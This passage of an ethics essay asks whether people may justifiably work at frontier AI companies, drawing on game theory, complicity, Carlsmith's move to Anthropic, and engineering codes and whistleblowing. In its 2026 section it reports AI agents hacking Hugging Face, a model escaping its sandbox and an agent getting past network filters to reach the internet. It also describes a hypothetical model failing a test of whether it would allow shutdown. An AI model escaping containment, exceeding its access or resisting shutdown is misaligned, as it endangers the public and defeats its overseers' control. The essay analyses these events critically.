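AI companies make the same argument about one another, and people often describe their situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two AI companies can each race or slow down. A company that races wins the market if its rival slows down, and if the rival races too, it avoids losing money and influence to a company that may be less careful. So both race, although both would prefer that neither did.

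Axios uses this comparison and reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta who signed the July 2026 statement said "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials. Yet OpenAI had just paused its training after its AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, so a company can evidently slow down alone for a while. A long slowdown is harder because American companies and policymakers fear it would give the lead to China, whose freely downloadable models are catching up.

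The race may not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would rather race alone than slow down together. An executive who thinks that racing has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that a joint slowdown would remove most of that risk, shouldn't want to race alone. For such executives, the race is closer to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, and each hunts hare alone if he doubts the others. Companies run by such people would slow down if they trusted one another to do the same. A treaty with inspections could provide that trust, whereas in a true prisoner's dilemma it would also have to punish cheats.

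In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith says he thinks the technology AI developers are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that cures and economic growth don't currently justify a risk of that size. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else will otherwise build it. He considers some versions of this justification bad, such as that others will build it anyway and one wants to be "part of the action".

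If Carlsmith is right, the justification would disappear once governments and companies agreed to hold back until they knew how to build superintelligence safely. He supports such an agreement. Developers who rely on the race argument should support one too, since by their own account they take part only because no such agreement exists. It would be hard to believe a company that said it was racing because of its competitors but lobbied against rules that would restrain them all.

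Some philosophers would say that Anthropic should stop even without an agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy of yourself, you should stay silent because your copy will make the same choice, even though you can't influence it. Perhaps people who merely reason in similar ways should also choose the policy they would want the whole group to follow. Nobody wants everyone to race, so on this view Anthropic shouldn't race.

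Carlsmith replies that some current and potential competitors apparently intend to proceed whatever anyone else does. They don't reason as Anthropic does, so Anthropic can't treat its own decision as a guide to theirs. He concedes that some decision theories might tell Anthropic to follow the policy these companies would adopt if they were wiser, but he finds that less natural.

His reply shows that the race wouldn't stop, but it doesn't show that the people who reason alike should carry on. Suppose 10,000 people build frontier AI and 6,000 of them reason like Carlsmith. If all 6,000 stopped, the other 4,000 would continue, probably more slowly and less carefully. That could be better or worse than the present race, depending on how much slower and less careful they were.

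An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities made a similar argument in 2025, in the LessWrong discussion *Safety researchers should take public stance*. The employee thought a worldwide halt lasting decades would be much better than the current course, and would probably quit "for decision theory reasons" if large fractions of the staff at other companies felt the same way. But the employee believed the opponent was a "defect-bot", a player that always betrays the other side. Someone in the same discussion asked another participant whether they had approached people at the Chinese companies DeepSeek or Alibaba about an alliance, and anyone who uses this excuse should be able to answer that question. The signatures of July 2026 suggest that more people at rival American companies would like to slow down than the employee supposed, although signing is much easier than quitting.

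The race argument takes other people's decisions as fixed, which is reasonable for one engineer but not for a whole profession. An engineer at OpenAI can say that engineers at Anthropic would do the work anyway, and they can say the same about OpenAI. One reply to *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, another LessWrong post, makes a related point about careers advice. It says that treating the choice to take a job only as an individual decision can be limiting, and raises the question of what would happen if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these jobs.

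### Killing mice for money

In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested how markets affect people's willingness to do harm. Participants chose between saving a mouse's life and receiving money, as Improbable Research's *Experimentally kill a mouse in/for/because of the market* (2013) explains. When they decided alone, 45.9% were willing to have the mouse killed for €10, compared with 75.9% in a market with several buyers and sellers. Falk attributes the increase partly to participants thinking that if they don't trade, someone else will, according to the University of Bonn press release *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013).

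That can't be the whole explanation, because participants were also much more willing to kill the mouse in a market with one buyer and one seller, where nobody else could step in if either refused. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir repeated the experiment and got the same main result, but concluded from further tests that repeated trading had caused it rather than the market itself.

A later experiment by Falk and colleagues is a cleaner test, because it involved no trading. Of its 252 participants, 124 decided alone whether to take €10 and have one mouse gassed. They first watched a video of mice dying in this way. The other 128 were in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Everyone in a group chose at the same time, and anyone who chose the money got €10, but if even one person did so, all eight mice died. (The mice were left over from laboratory breeding and would all have died without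 the experiment, but participants learned this only afterwards.)

People in groups were significantly more likely to choose the money, and all the groups' mice died. Participants who thought their own choice was less likely to be decisive were also more likely to kill. They had reason to think so, because refusing could save the mice only if all seven others refused too. If each of them had a 45.9% chance of taking the money, as in the 2013 experiment, the chance of that was 1.4%. Giving up €10 in a group therefore saved about a tenth of a mouse on average, compared with one mouse for certain when deciding alone.

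Falk and colleagues found the same pattern when people chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer. In one version, group members chose in turn, and almost nobody gave up the €10 after learning that someone before them had chosen it.

Engineers have a weaker excuse than the people in these groups, because one willing participant was enough to kill the mice, whereas a frontier model takes many people to build. The experiment more closely resembles the race between companies than the choice facing an individual engineer, since a single reckless company might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

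People don't always use the excuse when it is available. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2017) reported that participants didn't use it if a social norm clearly marked the selfish choice as immoral. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to choose selfishly when someone else would otherwise have done so. The published version (2023) is more cautious, concluding only that the results are consistent with a clear norm limiting the effect. There is no settled norm against building frontier AI, so developers are probably among the people most susceptible to the excuse. This gives some support to those who want to stigmatise the work, though choosing a career is very different from making a choice about a few euros.

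Giorgia Romagnoli and colleagues studied markets in which each person could trade many times, so one unscrupulous trader could easily replace several scrupulous ones. According to the abstract in the University of Bologna's *Research seminar Giorgia Romagnoli University of Amsterdam*, moral restraint disappeared completely in these markets, mainly because participants believed that others would trade if they didn't. Participants also came to underestimate how moral other people were. AI developers who are sure that someone else would take their place may be underestimating their colleagues in the same way.

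## Justification: working inside an AI company to make it safer

Premise 4 allows that developers who knowingly contribute to a wrongful enterprise may be justified in doing so. Apart from the race, the main justification people offer is that a worried person can make a dangerous company safer by working there. Joe Carlsmith gave an unusually candid version of this defence in November 2025, when he joined Anthropic to help write the "constitution" that sets out how its AI model, Claude, should behave.

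### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith's essay is long and full of qualifications, but the argument comes to this:

1. The technology that companies like Anthropic are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future.
2. No company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.
3. No private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive.
4. Anthropic nevertheless probably does more good than harm.
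5. Even if it did more harm than good, one person's work there could still do more good than harm, and be morally permissible.
6. Carlsmith's own work there might be the best way for him to help.

The first three steps would fit well in an argument for closing Anthropic down, and Carlsmith agrees that a wiser and better coordinated world wouldn't let any company do what Anthropic is doing. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising safety plan he could find, which depends either on luck or on getting AIs that aren't yet superintelligent to solve the problem in time. He thinks everyone who works at Anthropic should face the fact that the company might play an important part in human extinction.

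His case for (4) is that a frontier company can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as studying the newest models and publishing what goes wrong, or showing other companies how to test for danger. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that their benefits outweigh its part in speeding up the race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He notes that this thought experiment may mislead, because Anthropic has absorbed many safety researchers who would otherwise be working elsewhere.

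In a footnote, Carlsmith says he is wary of counting on Anthropic to do good things that would seriously hurt it commercially. This is a bigger problem for (4), because some of the most valuable things Anthropic could do, such as dropping out of the race if its models became too dangerous, would hurt it a great deal. If we count only the good things that wouldn't seriously hurt it, (4) is much less convincing.

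That makes (5) important. Carlsmith admits that people who join an organisation should by default expect to help it do more of what it already does. He thinks particular jobs can be exceptions, and he relies mainly on an intuition that people he knows, such as Evan Hubinger, are right to do safety work at AI companies. The intuition seems correct for some jobs. An inspector at a badly run chemical plant can do a lot of good without believing the plant should be open. But people tend to think well of their friends' careers, so Carlsmith's acquaintances aren't the best cases for testing the intuition.

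The obvious objection to (6) is that a well-written constitution doesn't help if the model disobeys it, and most of the danger may come from disobedience. Carlsmith gives this objection some weight, but answers that a model could also cause a disaster by following its instructions, much as King Midas got exactly what he asked for. The instructions also matter for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

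### How the job might change him

Before Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he and the company agreed on what he could publish. Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his own work there, but he can write about anything else without its approval, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If he can't write what he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. He admits that the agreement can't protect him from social pressure or from being too busy to write.

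Carlsmith plans to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic and would be fine if his shares in it lost their value. One reader asked why he would take shares when he might one day have to judge whether further training was safe. Carlsmith replied that he would accept them for now and might give them up later. He wanted the money partly to donate and partly for himself and his family.

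He had also published many of his views on AI before joining, which should make any drift easier to notice, and he intends to keep talking to people with other perspectives. He won't promise never to move closer to his colleagues' opinions, since they might be right. He wrote the essay partly to show how limited his endorsement of Anthropic is, in response to the worry that his presence will make people trust the company too much. In it he criticises, for example, Anthropic's former practice of making departing staff sign secret agreements not to disparage it. But he doesn't accept a duty to speak out every time he disagrees with his employer.

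Carlsmith says he will leave if he concludes that the job was a mistake, though he thinks he is more likely to leave for better work elsewhere. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would. One reader asked him how anyone would know that the time had come, which the essay doesn't explain.

### The case for refusing, in his own words

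One critic called Carlsmith's essay "incredible" because it read as a full justification for not working at Anthropic and then concluded the opposite. The critic thought that Carlsmith was using convoluted arguments to defend something he knew was wrong, and that he had ignored the option of opposing the company, perhaps by campaigning for an international treaty as a lobbyist or diplomat. Another reader answered that Carlsmith simply weighed the arguments differently. Readers disagreed with the critic by sixteen votes to three, but they also disagreed with Carlsmith's essay by six to three.

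A safety researcher can believe, without contradiction, that her company should never have started building AI and still work there to reduce the danger it has created. However, the company creates new risk with every new model. If it would not build the next one without safety researchers, then joining them helps it to go ahead. She therefore needs to know whether her company would go ahead without people like her, or whether it uses their presence to reassure governments and recruits.

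The complaint about alternatives is more serious. Carlsmith supports a global agreement to hold back and argues that insiders can promote one by sharing credible evidence of danger. But he says much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, and declines to go into the details. The essay therefore leaves out the comparison his critic most wanted.

### What 80,000 Hours advises

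In its careers guide, 80,000 Hours defends working inside an AI company to make it safer for only a few kinds of job. It recommends research on alignment and related technical problems, some AI governance work, designing a company's rules for releasing models safely, and protecting model weights from theft. It advises people to avoid nearly all other jobs, from training more powerful models to marketing and recruitment, unless they trust a company's leadership enough to "feel awesome" about it.

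The value of some of these jobs depends more heavily on how responsible the company is. Preventing the theft of a dangerous model is probably useful even at an irresponsible company, but handling that company's communications probably isn't. The guide also says that nobody should take a job mainly in the hope of changing the company's culture, because one employee often can't change it.

The guide warns about "golden handcuffs": AI companies pay very well and often reward people for staying, at least for the first few years, so some people stay longer than they think they should. It recommends keeping savings and friends outside the company. It also advises staff to watch for changes in their job, because some companies have reportedly encouraged applicants for safety roles to try out for other ones.

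This advice is becoming outdated. 80,000 Hours published the guide in June 2023 and last updated it substantially in August 2024, using three surveys of people it regarded as experts. That was two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The general warnings about money and social pressure still hold, but a 2024 judgment about which companies are responsible is a poor reason to join one now.

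The guide also discloses, as a conflict of interest, that a co-founder of 80,000 Hours' largest funder is married to Anthropic's president. Carlsmith used to work for the same funder. These ties don't make their arguments wrong, and the guide warns readers against most jobs at Anthropic. But someone who wants independent advice should probably ask other people as well.

### Choosing the lesser evil

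After the war, many Germans who had kept their posts under the Nazis said they had stayed to prevent something worse. Hannah Arendt distrusted this defence and discussed it in her 1964 essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*. She thought that people who choose the lesser evil soon forget that they chose an evil. Officials had accepted one anti-Jewish measure after another because refusing might have made things worse, until nothing worse could have happened. But she allowed that staying might have made political sense if the people inside had tried to overthrow Hitler early on.

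Standards can slip gradually in any organisation, including an AI company. One of Carlsmith's footnotes describes a possible example at Anthropic. Some early investors apparently got the impression that the company had committed to not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities, which would be at odds with what it does now. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic really was reluctant at first and took costly steps to hold back. He sees a difference between breaking a promise and benefiting from a sincere reluctance that later gives way.

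That may be fair to the company. But an engineer who joined because Anthropic was holding back had a new decision to make once it stopped, and Arendt's worry is that by then the engineer wouldn't have noticed the decision.

### Dirty hands

Lepora and Goodin think a compromise with wrongdoers can be right and still leave a person complicit. Lepora and Joseph Millum applied this view to doctors in *The Tortured Patient* (2011). If torturers ask a doctor to treat their victim, the treatment may allow them to resume the torture, but refusing would abandon a patient who needs help. Lepora and Millum argue that the doctor should sometimes agree, even though this means being complicit in the torture, and that the decision depends partly on what the patient wants. An AI safety researcher has a similar dilemma, but she can't ask everyone in the world whether they want her to stay.

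If this is right, premise 4 needs a small correction. A good justification removes the blame for contributing to a wrong, but not the complicity. The researcher must still answer for what she did, even though she can justify it.

Michael Walzer thinks that a person can be guilty even of a justified act. In *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973), he imagines a politician who orders the torture of a captured rebel leader to find out where the rebels have planted bombs. Walzer thinks the order may be right, but that the politician has still done wrong and should feel guilty, and would be a worse person if he were merely pleased with the result.

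Bernard Williams's work on moral conflict helps explain how someone can be guilty of doing the right thing. When two obligations conflict, the one we rightly set aside doesn't vanish, and it can leave what philosophers call a moral remainder, something we still owe or rightly regret. For example, if you miss a friend's wedding because you had to drive an injured stranger to hospital, you did the right thing but still owe your friend an apology.

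In *Politics and Moral Character* (1978), Williams added a practical reason for wanting people to feel this way. He argued that only those who are reluctant to do something nasty when it is necessary have much chance of refusing when it isn't. This is also a good reply to Arendt, because someone who still minds doing such things hasn't forgotten that they are bad.

A safety researcher whose work only makes models less dangerous may have nothing to regret. But if she also helps her company go ahead, she owes the people it endangers honesty about the danger and support for rules that would make her compromise unnecessary. Her position is weaker than that of Walzer's politician in one respect, since nobody elected her to get her hands dirty for them. Walzer also thought that people with dirty hands should face some penalty. Safety researchers at AI companies get large salaries and often shares,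 so giving much of this away would help show that they didn't compromise for the money.

### Four conditions

A person can justify working inside an AI company on the grounds that she makes it safer only if she reduces the risk by more than she adds, has no comparable option outside, keeps her independence, and has decided in advance what would make her leave.

The first condition is the hardest to check. Take the imaginary project that kills 80 million people in expectation. Suppose a researcher makes the model a thousandth less dangerous, which saves 80,000 lives in expectation. Her work also makes the model more useful, so the company earns more and rushes the next model, which kills 30,000 people in expectation. On balance, she saves 50,000 lives. Nobody can measure such numbers in real life, but she can find out which of her results the product teams have used and whether her tests have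 ever delayed a launch. If every model she tested came out on schedule, she should suspect that the testing is a formality.

Even if she passes that test, she may be in the wrong job. Suppose she could save 60,000 lives at a nonprofit that studies AI risks while adding only 5,000 deaths. That would be a net gain of 55,000 lives, more than she achieves by staying. Her case for staying is weaker still if the company could hire someone who would do 80% as much good and 80% as much harm, because her presence then saves only 10,000 lives. She can't consistently claim to be easily replaceable when discussing the harm she does and indispensable when discussing the good.

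According to 80,000 Hours, safety jobs at frontier companies can be very hard to fill, and they often come with stronger models and more computing power than an outsider could get. But it also says that government institutes can't match the companies' pay, so the institutes may need her more. She can best compare the two options by applying for an outside job and asking what access it would give her.

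Independence is easier to test. She can work out whether she could live on half her pay, and recall when she last told a superior something unwelcome. She can ask a friend who distrusts the company to compare what she wrote before joining with what she writes now. Carlsmith does fairly well on independence, apart from the shares.

He does less well on deciding in advance when to leave. "If I conclude that this was a mistake" is honest but not very useful, because the job may change what she can conclude. "If the company releases a model that failed its own safety tests" is much better. She should write this condition down before her first day and give a copy to someone who will remind her of it. A defender of the companies could reasonably reply that nobody can predict which events will matter, and that a rigid rule might force her out just when she is most useful. She could instead promise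 that, if the event happens, she will either leave or explain publicly why she is staying.

### Does the defence cover capabilities staff?

An engineer who trains more powerful models usually can't say that her work makes them safer, so she has to argue that her company is so much more responsible than its rivals that the world is better off if it stays ahead. Her case depends on step (4) of Carlsmith's argument, whereas a safety researcher can fall back on step (5).

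80,000 Hours accepts that boosting an unusually careful company could be good even if it speeds up AI. But employees of several companies may each believe that theirs is the careful one, and most of them must be wrong. Its guide warns applicants that staff will sincerely praise the company's effect on the world, because the people who work there are mostly those who believe in it.

Another defence is that a few years of capabilities work will make an engineer much better at safety work later. An anonymous expert quoted by 80,000 Hours thinks this does little damage. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would increase their number by only 1/6,000. But if the field's work creates a 10% chance of killing everyone, 1/6,000 of that risk is about 133,000 expected deaths. Even if an extra researcher adds only a hundredth of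 this, she adds about 1,300 expected deaths, and she may never switch to safety. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people could use it to excuse almost anything, though it doesn't reject it completely.

The defence fails for most capabilities staff. It is a little easier to make for someone who adapts finished models to particular uses, since 80,000 Hours thinks scaling up the next model does the most to speed up progress. An engineer who had good reason to trust her company, but turns out to be mistaken, has an excuse for what she did rather than a justification.

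### Did insiders make a difference in 2026?

OpenAI provides most of the public evidence. In August it slowed its development of frontier models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face attack and early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company's safety framework calls "critical". *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

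On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, relied on the assumption that the model couldn't reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to have to pause again. By early October, OpenAI had resumed frontier training without internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

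OpenAI also gave up a release, confirming on 28 September that it wouldn't launch GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (quoted in Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Researchers had raised concerns during internal tests, and the launch had been due in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

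The cancelled launch is the best evidence for the inside defence. People tested a model and reported what they found, and the company abandoned a product it had expected to sell within weeks. The pauses are weaker evidence, because both followed embarrassing incidents, and Condon notes that lawmakers were already pressing the companies to slow down. Public pressure might have been enough without insiders. Still, the company could not have recognised that its safety case had failed if nobody had written one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, proposes requiring such documentation to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

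These successes were also limited. The September pause ended less than two weeks after the incident that caused it. Neither the model that escaped its sandbox nor the agent that got onto the internet had been released, so cancelling a launch wouldn't have prevented either incident. Insiders who can block a release but not a training run have little control over the danger that worries them most.

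Within days of the cancellation, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside research group OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says all three mishandled sensitive information, but it hasn't disclosed exactly what they did or linked the firings to METR. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) reports that the three also fear OpenAI may go back on a recent safety commitment, which the company denies.

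Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the three say that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak up. If that is true, those colleagues have lost much of what could justify their staying, even if OpenAI had good reasons. A safety researcher who keeps quiet about a problem may do little more than reassure people by working there.

In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that staff at both companies feared the models they had built. Some of them may see this as a reason to stay, so that someone is there to object before a launch. But the models exist because they and their colleagues made them. Anyone who wrote down on joining that they would leave if their company built something it couldn't safely release should reread what they wrote.

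## Professional duty: what engineering ethics asks of the people who build

A bridge inspector who finds a crack must report it, even if she had no part in building the bridge. The duty comes with her job, and she breaches it by keeping quiet, whether or not anyone else has done wrong. She cannot excuse her silence by saying that another inspector would have kept quiet too. If AI developers have duties of this kind, they can be at fault even if the arguments about complicity fail.

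### What the codes require

The National Society of Professional Engineers represents licensed engineers in the United States. The first rule in its code of ethics is to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". IEEE, a large society of electrical and electronics engineers, uses the same words. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society for computer scientists, has a similar rule and bases its code on the understanding that "the public good is always the primary consideration" (ACM, 2018).

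The codes differ more over what an engineer should do if her employer overrules her. The NSPE code is the strictest. If the employer's decision endangers life or property, she must notify the employer and "such other authority as may be appropriate". If the employer insists that she complete or sign plans that don't meet engineering standards, she must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project.

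ACM tells computing professionals to report any sign of a risk that might lead to harm. If their leaders don't act, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle, but ACM adds that careless reports can do harm too. IEEE members promise to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public, but their code doesn't specify whom they should tell, and it has no rule for an engineer whose employer overrules her. It does forbid members, including managers, to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation.

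Engineers also promise to keep their employers' secrets. NSPE allows them to reveal confidential information only if the law or the code authorises it. ACM makes an exception for evidence that somebody has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code, but only "appropriate authorities" should see it. None of the three codes mentions going to a journalist.

Only ACM mentions machine learning, which it says calls for "extraordinary care". If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers must keep reassessing them or not deploy it. This rule may be less demanding than it sounds for companies whose researchers admit they can't reliably align their models, because a company can reply that it reassesses its models all the time. The rule is also about deployment, and the OpenAI agent that reached the internet in September 2026 was still in training.

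NSPE's rule about withdrawing has a similar gap, because it depends on engineering standards and frontier AI has few settled ones. ACM's code partly fills this gap by giving computing professionals a duty to make sure somebody develops standards of care when a system is becoming part of society's infrastructure and no proper standards exist.

### Why would a code bind anyone?

The philosopher Michael Davis, who later served on the task force that wrote ACM's code, argued in his influential 1991 essay *Thinking Like an Engineer* that a professional code is an agreement among engineers that protects each of them. Employers often press engineers to cut corners, and an engineer who refuses alone may lose her job to someone who will comply. A code protects her partly by making her harder to replace, because other engineers keep to the same standards. Davis therefore holds that an engineer who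 enjoys this protection but breaks the rules takes unfair advantage of the others.

Davis's main example comes from the night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised against launching. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund changed his mind. Davis argues that Lund wasn't free to stop thinking like an engineer, because the company needed an engineer in his position. The same argument applies to a scientist who runs the research division of an AI company and is under pressure to approve a launch.

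The obvious objection is that AI developers have never made such an agreement. Nobody needs a licence to train a neural network, and no professional body can stop anyone from doing it. American examiners introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013, but dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. Many AI researchers trained in mathematics or physics and have never joined ACM. Its code is addressed to "anyone who uses computing technology in an impactful way", but ACM can't bind people who haven't joined, and expulsion might have little effect on a researcher who has.

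The objection shows that AI development isn't a profession in Davis's sense, but AI developers may still have a duty to protect the public. *Ethics and the organizational person* argues that this duty isn't special to engineers and that any other employee in the same position would have it too. If that is right, lacking a licence doesn't exempt a developer. American states also generally let manufacturers' in-house engineers work without a licence, but few people would say this excused Ford's engineers from trying to prevent fires in its cars.

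AI developers lack the support a profession provides. A licensed engineer who refuses to sign a drawing can tell her boss that signing it could end her career, and that any other licensed engineer would face the same risk. An AI researcher can't honestly say either.

### When should an engineer go public?

An employee can report a danger inside her organisation, to an outside authority or to the public. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) notes that public disclosure raises the most ethical questions. The whistleblower breaks a confidence and may do her colleagues a lot of damage, so philosophers have tried to work out when she is permitted to go public and when she is obliged to.

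The business ethicist Richard De George proposed the standard test in a 1981 essay. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes his wording. Engineers may go public about an unsafe product if:

1. it will do serious and considerable harm;
2. they have told their superiors; and
3. they have tried every channel inside the company, including the board of directors.

They are obliged to do so only if, in addition:

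4. they have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer; and
5. there is strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

De George later relaxed the fifth condition to require only a reasonable chance of success. *Exercise Resources (Hughes Obligatory)*, a teaching page about a case at Hughes Aircraft, sets out this 1990 version.

Davis thinks De George's test gets the facts about whistleblowers wrong. *On complicity theory* (Kline, 2006) lists his three objections as the paradoxes of burden, missing harm and failure. Whistleblowers often lose their careers, which is a lot to ask of someone whose only duty is to help strangers. Some of them expose wrongs, such as fraud, that don't injure anyone. And they rarely prevent the harm they report, so the test would hardly ever oblige them to speak.

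Davis argues instead that whistleblowers must speak to avoid complicity. As Kenyon summarises Davis's conditions in *Repercussions and responsibility*, an employee must blow the whistle if she learned of the wrong through her work, belongs to the organisation voluntarily, and believes that it is acting wrongly and that her own work will contribute to this unless she speaks. These beliefs must be justified and true. Davis doesn't require evidence that speaking would work.

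Ford began selling the Pinto in 1970 with its fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture it. Ford's crash tests had shown the problem. Federal regulators later counted 27 deaths in the resulting fires, and Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars in 1978.

De George concluded that Ford's engineers had no obligation to go public about the Pinto. They had told their managers about the risk, and he thought it was up to management, not engineers, to decide how much safety to pay for. The car also met the federal standards of the time, so an impartial observer might not have been convinced of the risk. Under Davis's theory, an engineer who had worked on the tank and rightly thought it was wrong to sell the car would have to go public, but a colleague who believed the Pinto was about as safe as other small cars would not. That belief had some basis. The legal scholar Gary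 Schwartz later found that the Pinto's overall death rate was fairly typical of small cars, though it did worse for fires after rear-end collisions.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, 34 people at three sites held a teleconference about the next day's launch of the space shuttle Challenger, according to TU Delft's *The challenger launch decision*. Thiokol's engineers, including Roger Boisjoly, feared that cold weather would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints, and they advised against launching below 53°F. *Engineering practice and engineering ethics* describes how NASA managers challenged their analysis and complained that the engineers were in effect adding new launch criteria on the eve of the flight. Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. Challenger launched the next day, and its seven astronauts died.

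De George's test, read strictly, wouldn't even have permitted Boisjoly to phone a newspaper that night, because he hadn't taken his concerns to the board. That can't be right when only hours were left, and De George did call his conditions a rule of thumb. But Boisjoly probably had no obligation to phone anyone either, because his data on cold weather were incomplete and he had no strong evidence that a call at midnight would stop the launch.

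Davis applies his theory to Boisjoly's later testimony to a presidential commission about the teleconference. The astronauts were already dead, so the testimony couldn't save them. Davis argues that Boisjoly was still obliged to give it, because he believed Thiokol was misleading the government about the cause of the accident and didn't want his work to be part of that. A defender of De George could reply that the testimony was meant to protect the next crew. Kline thinks Davis misreads both Challenger and the Pinto.

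Suppose an AI engineer who helped train a model sees that it failed a test of whether it would let people shut it down. Her managers decide to release it anyway. If the board ignores her too, De George would permit her to go public. But he might not say she must, because an impartial observer could doubt that the model would behave as badly outside the test, and she would rarely have strong evidence that publicity would stop the release.

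| | De George: permitted? | De George: obliged? | Davis: obliged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto engineer | Only after going to the board | No | Yes, if selling the car was wrong and she knew it |
| Boisjoly before the launch | Strictly, no | No | Yes, if he thought the launch was wrong and not just a mistake |
| Boisjoly's testimony | Arguably | Not to save that crew | Yes |
| AI engineer | Yes, after going to the board | Perhaps, under the 1990 version | Yes, if releasing the model is wrong |
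| Outside auditor who sees the same test | Yes, after trying the company's channels | Perhaps, under the 1990 version | No |

De George's fifth condition requires strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm, however bad the harm would be. Suppose a release adds one chance in 10,000 that everyone will die, which means 800,000 expected deaths, and going public has a 5% chance of removing that risk. Speaking out would save 40,000 lives in expectation, but a 5% chance of success would not meet the condition. De George was thinking about cars, and for much larger dangers a small chance of success should be enough, provided the engineer's evidence is good.

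One objection to Davis's theory is that it gives the auditor no duty to reveal the test, however many lives she could save, because she contributed nothing to the model. Kline raises the related objection that Davis can't explain why governments and the public protect whistleblowers even though disclosures can lead to job losses and lose shareholders money. The natural explanation is that whistleblowers prevent harm. Davis could accept this as a reason for the public to protect them and still say that their own duty has another source. It seems that people can be obliged to speak either because they contributed to the work or because they could prevent harm, and the AI engineer may well have both reasons.

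NSPE's code is simpler and stricter than either theory. If an employer overrules an engineer and endangers life, the engineer must notify an appropriate authority, even if no one is likely to listen. This duty applies only to particular dangers that the authority doesn't know about. Evan Hubinger has already said publicly that AI may kill everyone, so he has nothing new to report about the general danger, but he still has to decide whether to keep working on AI.

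### A project that can't work

In 1985 the Pentagon appointed the computer scientist David Parnas to a panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles. The panel paid $1,000 a day. Parnas had advised the military for years and had no objection to defence work, but he resigned within weeks because he concluded that nobody could ever trust the system's software.

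He gave several reasons. The programmers couldn't know what kinds of missiles and decoys the enemy would send. Large programs become reliable only after real use has exposed their faults, and the first real use of this one would be a nuclear war. The war would last only minutes, too little time to fix the software. If the United States couldn't trust the shield, it would have to keep its own missiles, and the Soviet Union would probably build more in case the shield worked.

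Parnas later argued that taking part in such a project was unprofessional. He thought professionals are responsible for their own actions, whatever their employers tell them, and have to consider whether a task benefits society and whether they are solving the real problem or just pleasing a supervisor. Some colleagues privately agreed that the system would fail, but said the government would spend the money anyway and that it could pay for good research. Parnas thought they should have told the government the truth and turned the money down. NSPE asks only for the first, since its members must tell an employer if they believe a project won't succeed.

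The rest of the panel disagreed with Parnas about the facts. They concluded that the software was feasible if the system consisted of loosely connected parts that could work independently. Parnas's argument applies only to people who share his pessimism about the software, so the other panelists had no professional duty to resign.

Frontier AI differs from missile defence because the models work well enough that people pay to use them. But nobody yet knows how to control a system far more intelligent than people. It may also be impossible to test a method of control realistically beforehand because, as with Parnas's software, the first proper test would be the dangerous situation itself. If a researcher believes that her company can't solve this problem before it builds such a system, then on Parnas's view she shouldn't help build it.

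She might answer that alignment is unsolved rather than impossible. That is a good reason to do research on it, but not a reason to help build superintelligence on a schedule that doesn't depend on solving it. Parnas objected only to people taking money for a system they didn't believe in, not to research on software reliability.

### Do codes change what engineers do?

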